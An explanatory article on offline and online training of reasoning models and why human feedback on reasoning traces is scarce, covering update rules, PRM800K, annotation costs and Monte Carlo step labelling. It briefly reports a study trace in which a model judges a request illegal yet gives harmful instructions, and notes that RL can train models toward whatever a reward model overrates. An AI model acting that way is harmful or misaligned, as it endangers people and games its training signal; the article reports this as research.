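# Offline and Online Training for Long-Horizon Reasoning, and the Scarcity of Human Feedback on Reasoning Traces

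## What are offline and online training, and what makes reasoning long-horizon?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Such models became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts these two models as the first successful uses of a training method that rewards a model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct.

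Developers teach models to reason in two broad ways. In offline training, they first assemble a dataset, usually of worked solutions, which stays fixed as the model learns from it. In online training, the model attempts problems during training, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the model learns from the scores before trying again. People seldom score the reasoning itself in either case, because traces are long, technical and slow to check. Most feedback therefore comes from automatic checks, other models or existing collections of solutions.

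### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, then the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning trains a model from rewards rather than from examples to copy. In this setting, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reserves *trajectory* for the sequence of reasoning, actions and observations that a rollout produces, though many authors use the two words interchangeably.

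*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives a school algebra problem that is small enough to follow in full. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A correct trace runs as follows.

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x - 7.
3. So x/(3x - 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x - 7).
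5. Expanding, 5x = 6x - 14.
6. So x = 14.

The fraction is 14/35, which equals 2/5. A faulty trace might match this one for four lines but then fail to double the 7, which gives 5x = 6x - 7 and so x = 7. The fraction would then be 7/14, or one half.

Each line is a *step*. The term has no precise technical definition. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start a new line for each step so that software could split the solutions into steps. In the Stanford lecture *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kumar treats whole steps as the actions, while other accounts use tokens.

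The *reward* is a number that scores an attempt. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback on the final result only, so a checker that compares the final answer with 14 gives the correct trace a 1 and the faulty trace a 0. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, so it also locates the mistake in line 5. The two can give conflicting feedback on the same trace. If a trace contains 5x = 6x - 7 and then, through a second mistake, reaches x = 14, the outcome check still gives it a 1. Lightman and colleagues call such traces false positives and note that automatic grading marks them correct.

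### Two update rules

The simplest way to learn from a worked solution is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the example's text. For a prompt x and an example solution made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for the policy. The formula adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the example's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, and reverses the sign. After "5x = 6x -" in the trace, the token "14" adds 0.22 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if the probability is only 0.2. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total. Sebastian Raschka averages the loss over the response tokens instead of summing it, and explains that the prompt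 still shapes the prediction of every response token even though the model isn't directly trained to reproduce the prompt. For agents, which use software tools, the loss likewise covers only what the model wrote. *Interlock* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the model's reasoning, responses and tool calls, and treats the contents of the workspace as context.

Policy-gradient methods start from the model's own attempts. The goal is to maximise the expected reward of a rollout τ (tau), and in its plainest form the rule for changing the weights after one rollout is

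$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that action a becomes more likely in state s. R(τ) is the reward for the whole rollout, and α sets the step size. The rule raises the log-probability of every action in the rollout in proportion to the rollout's reward. Lambert derives it in two steps. First, the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average that a trainer can estimate by sampling rollouts. Second, the log-probability of a rollout is a sum of one term for the starting prompt, one for each of the model's actions, and one for each response from the environment. Only the model's actions depend on the weights, so the other terms drop out of the gradient. A trainer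 can therefore run a terminal or a website as the environment without modeling how it behaves.

The SFT update is the policy-gradient update with the reward set to 1 and the text taken from a dataset. If rewards are 0 or 1, the plain policy-gradient update amounts to SFT on the model's fresh attempts that passed the check, because failures have a weight of zero. Kumar orders the methods from SFT on reference solutions from a person or a bigger model, to fine-tuning on several correct solutions that the learner itself produced, to reinforcement learning, which also uses the learner's incorrect solutions.

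To learn from failures, trainers usually subtract a *baseline* from the reward, such as the average over a batch. Lambert shows that this reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. GRPO, an algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, uses the average over a group of attempts at the same problem. With one correct and one faulty attempt at the fraction problem, the average reward is 1/2, so the correct trace gets a weight of +1/2 and the faulty one -1/2. If their first four lines are identical, the updates on those lines cancel, and the net effect is to make "14" more likely and "7" less likely at the point where the traces diverge. Two long attempts rarely share more than their opening words, so the rule lowers the probability of every token in a failed attempt, including the tokens in correct steps. The underlying problem is *credit assignment*, or working out which steps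 caused a success or a failure.

### One problem, four records

The form in which a developer stores an attempt limits what a model can later learn from it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a software library for training language models, sets out formats for preference pairs, for single right-or-wrong labels and for step labels. Together with the plain SFT example, they would hold the fraction problem like this:

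| Record | What it contains besides the problem |
|---|---|
| SFT example | The correct trace |
| Preference pair | Chosen: the trace ending in 14. Rejected: the trace ending in 7 |
| Outcome label | The trace ending in 7, marked False |
| Step labels | The six lines of the faulty trace, marked True, True, True, True, False, False |

The SFT example does not contain the mistake. The preference pair includes it in the worse solution but does not mark the line where that solution went wrong. The outcome label does not mark the line either, and it provides no better attempt for comparison.

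Step labels locate the error, though the last label is debatable, since x = 7 does follow from 5x = 6x - 7. The sample record in Hugging Face's documentation marks a conclusion False when it rests on a false step. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by having their labellers stop at the first bad step, so their record of the faulty trace would end at line 5. They reasoned that without an easily checked answer, judging a solution wrong already means finding its first mistake, so stopping there keeps the labelling work similar for the two kinds of supervision. They also allowed a third label, neutral, for ambiguous steps, such as valid but unhelpful ones.

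An online run can start with less data than any of these records contains. It needs only the problem and its answer, 14, because the model generates the traces itself.

### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

When training data was collected, who wrote it and who judged it are three separate matters. People often conflate them by using "offline" to mean "learned from someone else's solutions" and "online" to mean "graded by a machine".

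Training can fall between fully online and offline. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure this by s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates the attempts. In fully online training, s = 1, so the newest weights generate every batch. In offline training, s is infinite because the generating model never changes. Lanchantin and colleagues call settings in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, semi-online.

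Data is *on-policy* if the current version of the model wrote it, and *off-policy* if an older version, another model or a person did. Online training is not always on-policy. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, can update the model several times on one batch, and after the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. The usual correction, which Lambert explains, is to weight each sample by how much more or less likely it has become under the new policy, and to cap that weight.

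A fixed dataset can also come from the model that will train on it. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 666,000 samples whose reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1-0528. Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*. The resulting model then wrote eight answers to each of 6,068 hard questions, and Qwen3-32B marked each answer +1 or -1 against the known solution. After filtering, 30,215 marked answers remained, slightly more than half of them wrong, and the model trained on these without generating any more. This second stage is offline, but its data was on-policy when training began and became off-policy only as the weights changed.

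Judgement can come from people or from automatic checks. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that recognises 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. For code, a common check is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on known inputs. Hao and colleagues used a language model as judge and gave it access to a terminal so that it could inspect the finished files and run its own checking scripts. Comparing two numbers and asking a language model for its opinion are both automatic, but they are not equally trustworthy. People can also contribute indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare answers beforehand, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and that model scores the new attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checking function does the scoring, and the reward model is optional.

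These are the combinations in common use:

| Attempts collected | Written by | Judged by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Another model | People | Training on pairs of another model's answers that annotators have ranked |
| Before training | Another model | Answer check | SFT on DeepSeek-R1-0528's maths solutions, keeping only the correct ones |
| Before training | The model itself | Another model | The second stage of Lu and colleagues |
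| During training | An earlier version, up to 100 updates old | Program | The semi-online maths runs of Lanchantin and colleagues |
| During training | The current version | Program | RLVR on maths problems with s = 1 |
| During training | The current version | People, through a reward model | RLHF on open-ended requests |

Step-by-step human judgement of a model's own stored attempts is harder to classify as offline or online training. The closest example is PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the steps of solutions from one fixed model. But Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a separate scoring model, not the model that wrote the solutions.

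### Two kinds of long horizon

A task is long-horizon when many dependent steps come before any checkable result. In mathematics the steps are all text, so each new state is just the old one with more text added. Kumar describes this setting as having deterministic dynamics and a sparse reward, which arrives only with the answer.

The fraction problem takes six lines. After distillation, Lu and colleagues' model averaged 22,535 tokens per response on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 25,993 on the 2025 AIME. After the offline stage that followed, the averages were 30,560 and 39,835. Responses get longer with harder problems and newer models. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 averaged between about 54,000 and 68,000 tokens per problem, roughly the length of a short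 novel. But length is a poor guide to difficulty. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest group of problems and 73,900 on the hardest, perhaps because models abandon a line of reasoning sooner when the problem is hard.

The other kind of long horizon arises when models act as agents. *SPROUT* (2026) divides an attempt at a software engineering task into turns. In each turn the model writes some reasoning followed by one or more tool calls, such as a command to edit a file or run a test. The *harness*, the software around the model, executes the calls in order and returns the results. The state now consists of the environment as those calls have left it and the context that the model retains. An error can therefore remain unseen in a file while the model works on something else. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) observes that a wrong early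 tool call may become visible only many turns later, and that a model that stops too soon can produce fluent output even though the task is unfinished. Hao and colleagues describe an agent that books the right flight but leaves the schedule and the budget unchanged.

For agents, the number of turns is as informative a measure of length as the number of tokens. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 39 to 42 turns for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 model and 70 to 74 for the 550-billion-parameter version. According to *SERA*, many coding trajectories are 32,000 tokens or longer. The training set of Hao and colleagues works out to about 17,000 model-written tokens per accepted attempt, excluding the files and tool results the model read.

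## Why is human feedback on reasoning traces scarce?

Human feedback on reasoning traces is scarce because a qualified person can need hours to check one trace carefully, while an online training run produces thousands of new ones. Hard problems need expert readers, and long traces contain detours that even experts find difficult to grade. Labels also become less useful as the model changes. PRM800K, the set of human step labels that OpenAI published in 2023, shows how expensive such feedback is and how useful it can be.

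### What 800,000 labels bought

Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of difficult high-school mathematics. A single model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and free of calculations that were hard to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked every other step negative, so a true statement could be marked negative if it relied on a calculation that the labeller couldn't easily check. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route.

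In the first phase, the model proposed several versions of each next step, labellers rated them all, and the solution continued from a good one picked at random. If every proposal was bad, labellers could write the step themselves. However, many proposals repeated one another, and solutions drifted into long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. The researchers therefore changed the method after about 40,000 labels, 5% of the eventual dataset.

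In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first negative step. The researchers also selected solutions more carefully, ranking them with the latest version of the *process reward model* (PRM) they were training, a model that scores each step of a trace. Labellers received the highest-scoring solutions that ended in a wrong answer, since each of these had to contain a mistake that the PRM had missed. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds.

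Before joining the second phase, each labeller answered 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers added more test questions in every round and removed labellers whose work declined too much. The 75% threshold allowed considerable disagreement, even though these were high-school problems and labellers knew the answers.

The project collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions and used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. The researchers discarded the rest because they served only for quality control or because the labeller couldn't complete the task. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

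To measure how much the labels helped, Lightman and colleagues had the solution-writing model attempt each of 500 held-out MATH problems 1,860 times and used the PRM to select the best attempt. The selected attempt had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems. They compared the PRM with majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and with an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether a solution's final answer is correct. The outcome model did slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM clearly beat both, with a lead that widened as the number of attempts grew. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, the PRM's selections were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

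These figures come from selecting among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the labels, so PRM800K doesn't show how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning against human step labels. The PRM's picks were also graded only by final answer, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how often the chosen reasoning was sound.

Human labels were too expensive even for the experiments that would have justified collecting them. The outcome model had been trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and on a more ordinary mix of them, so the large-scale comparison didn't isolate the effect of step labels. For a controlled comparison, the researchers used the finished PRM instead of people to label solutions for smaller reward models. The smaller models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. The estimate that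 choosing convincing wrong answers makes labelling 2.6 times more data-efficient comes from the same set-up, so that gain was measured only with a model as the labeller, not with people.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) had earlier compared step feedback with outcome feedback on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but that step feedback needed less data and reduced the number of right answers reached by bad reasoning. They attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to scale. In their own small experiments, a little step feedback performed about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and the advantage of step feedback appeared as the number of labels grew. If that explanation is right, human step labels help most when a developer buys a great many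 of them.

### Time and expertise

Harder problems make each label more expensive. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept 200 of the solutions, which contained 1,860 steps. The company Turing supplied the annotators, most of whom had advanced graduate training in mathematics. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review.

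The annotation took more than 500 hours, even though the annotators had the official solutions for reference. That comes to about 2.5 hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step, including reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most about 15 minutes to write a solution.

The grading rules explain part of the time annotators needed. A step that claimed "X follows from Y" earned no credit unless the solution had justified Y and applied it properly, so annotators had to check every lemma. They also labelled every step, including those after the first mistake, and counted any step that depended on a mistake as wrong. Strict grading matters for proofs because one gap can invalidate the whole argument. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

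Mistakes can be hard to spot in elementary work too. In one solution that Lightman and colleagues reprint, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts 30 possible exchanges, of which five send the same colour both ways, one for each colour, so its answer is 1/6. But once Alice has moved her ball, Bob has two of that colour and could return either, so ten exchanges qualify and the correct answer is 1/3. Every sentence of the faulty solution reads smoothly, and the PRM missed the error.

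The 2.5 hours went to checking solutions that were tidier than raw reasoning traces. Pandit and colleagues asked the models for exam-style proofs and removed badly formatted ones. The remaining solutions averaged about nine steps. The reasoning a model produces before reaching such a proof can be far longer and much less orderly.

### Long traces that change course

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 human-labelled reasoning traces. The traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and cover problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. Treating every paragraph as a step produced too many steps for people to label, and many were too slight to judge individually. GPT-4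 therefore grouped the steps into sections, an average of 16 per trace, each covering one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a calculation.

For each section, annotators recorded whether the model tried a new strategy, whether the section helped towards the right answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained reflection, where the model re-examines its earlier work. For each error, they noted the step where it began and wrote an explanation and a correction. Grouping steps into sections made the job manageable but lost some detail. Because GPT-4 decided where each section began and ended, it also had some influence over the human labels.

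About 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning they didn't lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections were redundant. These shares may be higher than in ordinary traces, because He and colleagues first used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors. Still, much of a long trace may contribute nothing to the answer, and a human reader can't know which parts to skip without reading them.

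Self-correction also undermines the rule that made PRM800K affordable, which was to stop labelling at the first error. That rule works when each step builds on the one before, because everything after a false step is then unreliable. But suppose a model working on the fraction problem in the previous section fails to double the 7 and reaches x = 7. It then checks the result, gets 7/14 instead of 2/5, returns to the expansion, corrects it and ends with 14. A labeller who stops at the first error never reaches the check or the correction, so the labels would be the same as for a trace that stopped at 7.

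Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step was correct. One abandoned mistake with a probability near zero therefore pulls the whole score towards zero, even if the rest of the trace is sound. Longer solutions also score lower. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a six-step solution scores 0.89 and a 100-step one scores 0.13. Lightman and colleagues described this bias as slight, which was fair for the short solutions they had.

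Annotators could label the whole trace, as they did for DeltaBench, but then someone has to decide how to label dead ends. A mathematician who tries a plausible method, finds that it fails and drops it has made no mistake, although the attempt added nothing to the final proof. DeltaBench therefore labels correctness and usefulness separately, which doubles the number of judgements. Traces have also grown longer. Those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in the previous section were on average 12 to 15 times as long as DeltaBench's.

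### How far annotators agree

Agreement between annotators depends heavily on what they have to judge. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked people to find the first mistake in traces from Google's PaLM 2. At least three people labelled each trace in four tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998.

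Annotators without special expertise reached these near-perfect figures because the researchers chose tasks in which mistakes would be unambiguous, such as a word out of alphabetical order. The traces were also short, averaging between 5 and 12 steps depending on the task, and annotators stopped at the first error, so they didn't have to judge steps built on an earlier mistake.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) used a less clear-cut task. Seven computer science graduate students who worked with language models read harmful requests and a model's reasoning about them, then predicted whether the model's final answer, which they couldn't see, would be safe. Each student judged the same 60 test cases. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.502 among the students who received only instructions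 and 0.290 among those who also received 100 labelled examples.

The examples may have made things worse by encouraging students to rely on misleading cues. In interviews afterwards, the students reported looking for cues such as the length of a trace or the word "illegal", which had no consistent connection with the outcome. With only seven people, the gap between the groups may also be partly chance. The task differs from grading, since a trace can point to one answer and the final answer can be different. But it resembles what a safety reviewer might want to do with a trace, and people who knew the field agreed only moderately.

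Projects that need reliable labels use more labour to resolve disagreements. He et al. had three people annotate each trace and two review it, while five others spot-checked the dataset. They also gave some traces to more than one group and required revisions when the groups' labels didn't match well enough.

### The price of labelling agent traces

For agent traces, annotators must also follow files, tool results and messages from other agents. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated what earlier projects had spent on human labels, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. For TRAIL, a dataset of errors in agent traces, one person spent an average of 35 minutes on a trace and four others spent 20 minutes each verifying the labels, for a total of 115 minutes, or about $38. For Who&When, which records which agent caused a failure and at which step, three experts spent a total of 84.3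 hours on 184 traces, or 27.5 minutes per trace. *MAADBench* describes this as the time for each annotator, but it is the combined time for all three, which is consistent with the paper's estimated cost of about $9.20 per trace.

| Traces | Annotators | Human time per trace | Cost per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proofs, Pandit and colleagues | Mostly people with graduate training in mathematics | About 150 minutes | About $50 at $20 an hour |
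| Long reasoning traces, He and colleagues | Master's and PhD graduates | No published figure | About $15 |
| Agent traces in TRAIL | One annotator and four verifiers | 115 minutes | About $38 at $20 an hour |
| Agent traces in Who&When | Three experts | 27.5 minutes | About $9.20 at $20 an hour |

He and colleagues report the $15 price per item, while the other prices depend on the assumed wage. One student in the safety study suggested $20 an hour as the minimum for careful work, so specialists in mathematics or software would probably cost more. Another student estimated that reading the 100 training examples properly would take at least 12 hours, and a third estimated 20. That is about 7 to 12 minutes per example just to study traces that already had labels.

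Labelling traces is expensive partly because the tools are poor. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers who study agent failures usually build a labelling tool for one project and then discard it. The paper's tool reads six trace formats and divides each run into steps. A language model can then suggest labels, which the annotator can overrule. The model takes three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call.

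Such suggestions could save people a lot of time, but evidence of their accuracy is limited. Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement, with a kappa of 0.82, on 22 answers about six runs. Both annotators in that comparison were language models, which may have agreed because they make the same mistakes.

### Labels that go stale

Human labels on reasoning steps stay correct but become less useful as models improve. For example, a label marking 5x = 6x - 7 as a wrong expansion of 5x = 2(3x - 7) is of little use for training a model that no longer makes that mistake, and nobody has yet labelled the mistakes it makes instead.

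Ma and colleagues tested how much mistakes vary between models by running five models through the same simulated escape rooms, where teams of agents had to pick a puzzle, tell real clues from fake ones, solve the clues and apply the results. DeepSeek-R1 told real clues from fake ones correctly 46.2% of the time, while the other four models did so at least 97% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 always chose the right puzzle to attempt, while GPT-5.4 did so only 65.6% of the time. Labels on one model's failures would therefore poorly represent the other's. Ma and colleagues conclude that researchers need to generate new traces and labels as models change. They avoid paying for labels by using artificial tasks in which a program can determine the right result of every action.

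Online training speeds up this ageing because the model changes with every update. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, but they still retrained the PRM in every round because each version could wrongly rate different solutions highly. If they had also trained the model writing the solutions, its mistakes would have changed between rounds too.

### What outsiders can't see

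Researchers outside the large companies also can't label the full reasoning of some commercial models, because the developers don't show it to users. DeltaBench contains no traces from OpenAI's o1 models, although He and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini as critics of other models' reasoning. Pandit and colleagues used three commercial models but labelled the proofs that those models gave as answers.

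Label sets can be private too. Ma and colleagues list one project, Silent Failures, that produced two labelled collections of agent traces and has released neither. Companies may own larger sets that they have never described. Pandit and colleagues note that the training methods of the leading closed models remain secret. Human feedback on reasoning is certainly scarce in public, but outsiders can't tell how scarce it is inside the companies. Labels may also be scarce for reasons other than cost, since some developers choose not to train on the content of traces at all.

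### A sum for one training run

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer wanted people to check every trace in an online run of 1,000 updates, with 1,024 traces per update. At 2.5 hours per trace, checking all 1,024,000 traces would take 2.56 million hours, or a year's work for 1,280 people working 2,000 hours each. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $51 million. The 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would cover about 73 of the 1,000 updates.

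The delay might be a bigger problem than the cost. In fully online training, the model can't start on the next batch until the scores for the previous one arrive. If 1,024 experts worked in parallel and each trace took 2.5 hours, 1,000 updates would take 2,500 hours, or more than 100 days of working around the clock. The computers would be idle for most of that time.

The 2.5-hour figure comes from competition proofs with several reviews, so it's too high for easier work. But even at Who&When's 27.5 minutes per trace, checking every trace in the run would take about 470,000 hours. Having people check one trace in a hundred, at 2.5 hours each, would take 25,600 hours, but the developer would need another way to score the rest.

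### Could people judge only the final answers?

One reply is that nobody needs to read the traces, because people could judge a sample of final answers and a reward model trained on their judgements could score the rest, as in RLHF. This solves several of the problems above. People read something short, and they read it before the run, so training never waits for them. It also works for requests that have no answer key, such as writing a summary. For simple mathematics it may lose little accuracy, since Uesato and colleagues found similar error rates with feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps.

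Checking only the final answer saves no time if the answer is itself an argument. Of the samples that Pandit and colleagues labelled, 78.5% came from open-ended questions, many of which ask for a proof. A person has to read a proof's steps to judge it, so the labellers spent the 2.5 hours on these "final answers". Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to become less common in more complex domains, which are also where developers most need human judgement.

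A short answer can also be right for the wrong reasons. In a small-scale experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained two outcome reward models on the same solutions, with one label per solution. The first model's labels came from checking the final answer. The second's came from the large PRM, which passed a solution only if every step seemed correct. The second model became noticeably better at picking correct solutions. The researchers attributed this to false positives, solutions with flawed reasoning that the answer check had marked as good. They add that false positives may be unusually common in MATH, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

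Reward models make mistakes, and a wider search finds more of them. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's picks became slightly worse as it chose from more attempts, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that it rated highly. The PRM still performed well on the same attempts. Reinforcement learning could make the weakness worse, because it would train the model that writes the solutions to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

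Agents can make mistakes on the way to a correct result. In the escape rooms of Ma and colleagues, between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. Huang and colleagues describe a question-answering run in which a worker agent had to confirm that a man was an actor. In its reasoning, the worker called him a software engineer, but it replied "yes". The run also wasted eight search cycles, yet it ended with the correct answer. Someone who saw only that answer would approve the whole run, and training would then make both the contradiction and the wasted searches more likely.

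Penalties can be misapplied in the same way. Chan and colleagues show a trace in which the model calls a request illegal and reasons that it shouldn't respond, then gives harmful instructions in its answer. A person who read only the answer would rightly give it a low score. But the plain update rules in the previous section would apply that score to every token the model wrote, including the passage that correctly identified the request as illegal.

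## What can replace human labels on individual steps?

Developers replace human step labels in two main ways. They can sample many continuations of a partial solution and count how many reach the known answer, or they can have a language model read and judge each step. Both cost far less than human labels. But the count measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid, and model judges miss many mistakes on hard problems. Some developers avoid step labels altogether and train on final results alone.

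### Monte Carlo labelling

Sampling continuations, or Monte Carlo labelling, needs only problems with known answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut a solution off after the step and have a model, the completer, finish it K times. The step's score is the share of completions that succeed:

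$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{K}$$

This share is a soft label. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

Take the faulty solution to the fraction problem, in which line 5 fails to double the 7. With K = 8, the completer might reach the right answer, 14, this often (the counts are invented for illustration):

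| Solution cut off after | Completions that reach 14 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the numerator x | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. The denominator is 3x - 7 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3. x/(3x - 7) = 2/5 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. 5x = 2(3x - 7) | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5. 5x = 6x - 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 6. x = 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft labels fall sharply at line 5, where the mistake is. Only one completion from there succeeds, by checking its result and going back to fix the expansion, so line 5 gets a hard label of 1. Line 6 is the first step with a hard label of 0, even though it follows correctly from line 5.

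Labelling these six lines takes 48 completions. In general, the number of completions is K times the number of steps, and each completion covers only the rest of the solution. Labelling long traces this way takes a lot of compute. For example, a 22,500-token trace cut into 100 steps would require 800 completions averaging about 11,000 tokens, or roughly 9 million tokens in total.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that the OmegaPRM method reduces computation by using binary search to find only the first wrong step. The completer starts from the middle of the solution, and the search moves to the second half if a completion succeeds and to the first half if none does. A 100-step solution then needs about seven starting points instead of 100. But the search is reliable only if completions that start after the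 first mistake always fail, so a trace that corrects itself can lead it to the wrong step.

### Reachable answers and valid steps

Completions estimate the chance of future success, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as the main weakness of Monte Carlo labels. The labels can be wrong because a capable completer may repair an incorrect step or a weak one may fail after a correct step.

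Suppose a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step. All eight completions will fail 43% of the time, giving the step a hard label of 0. Now suppose the completer also recovers from a certain wrong step and succeeds 10% of the time. At least one of eight completions will succeed 57% of the time, giving the wrong step a label of 1. Because both steps have the same success rate, running even a thousand completions wouldn't distinguish them.

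Reward models trained on such labels are poor at spotting bad reasoning behind a right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models on solutions with correct answers but at least one wrong step. Of two that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and the one trained on PRM800K's human labels in 38.2%.

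### Completions, judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, also compared three sources of labels by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced the model-judge labels by assessing every step of the solutions. The main test was ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. In a second test, best-of-8, each PRM picked one of eight attempts at a problem and was scored only on whether that attempt's final answer was correct.

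| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Grade-school part (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level part (Omni-MATH) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3% |
| Completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

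The fairest comparison is between completions and the model judge on the Qwen data, because both methods labelled the same solutions. Training on labels from completions gave better results on easy problems but much worse results on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, another part of the test, the PRM trained on completions accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct solutions, against 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This is consistent with completers often failing from correct steps on hard problems, which would teach the PRM to reject correct work.

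Human labels gave better results on ProcessBench with less than a third as much data. However, PRM800K covers different problems and solutions, so the difference may not be entirely due to the labellers.

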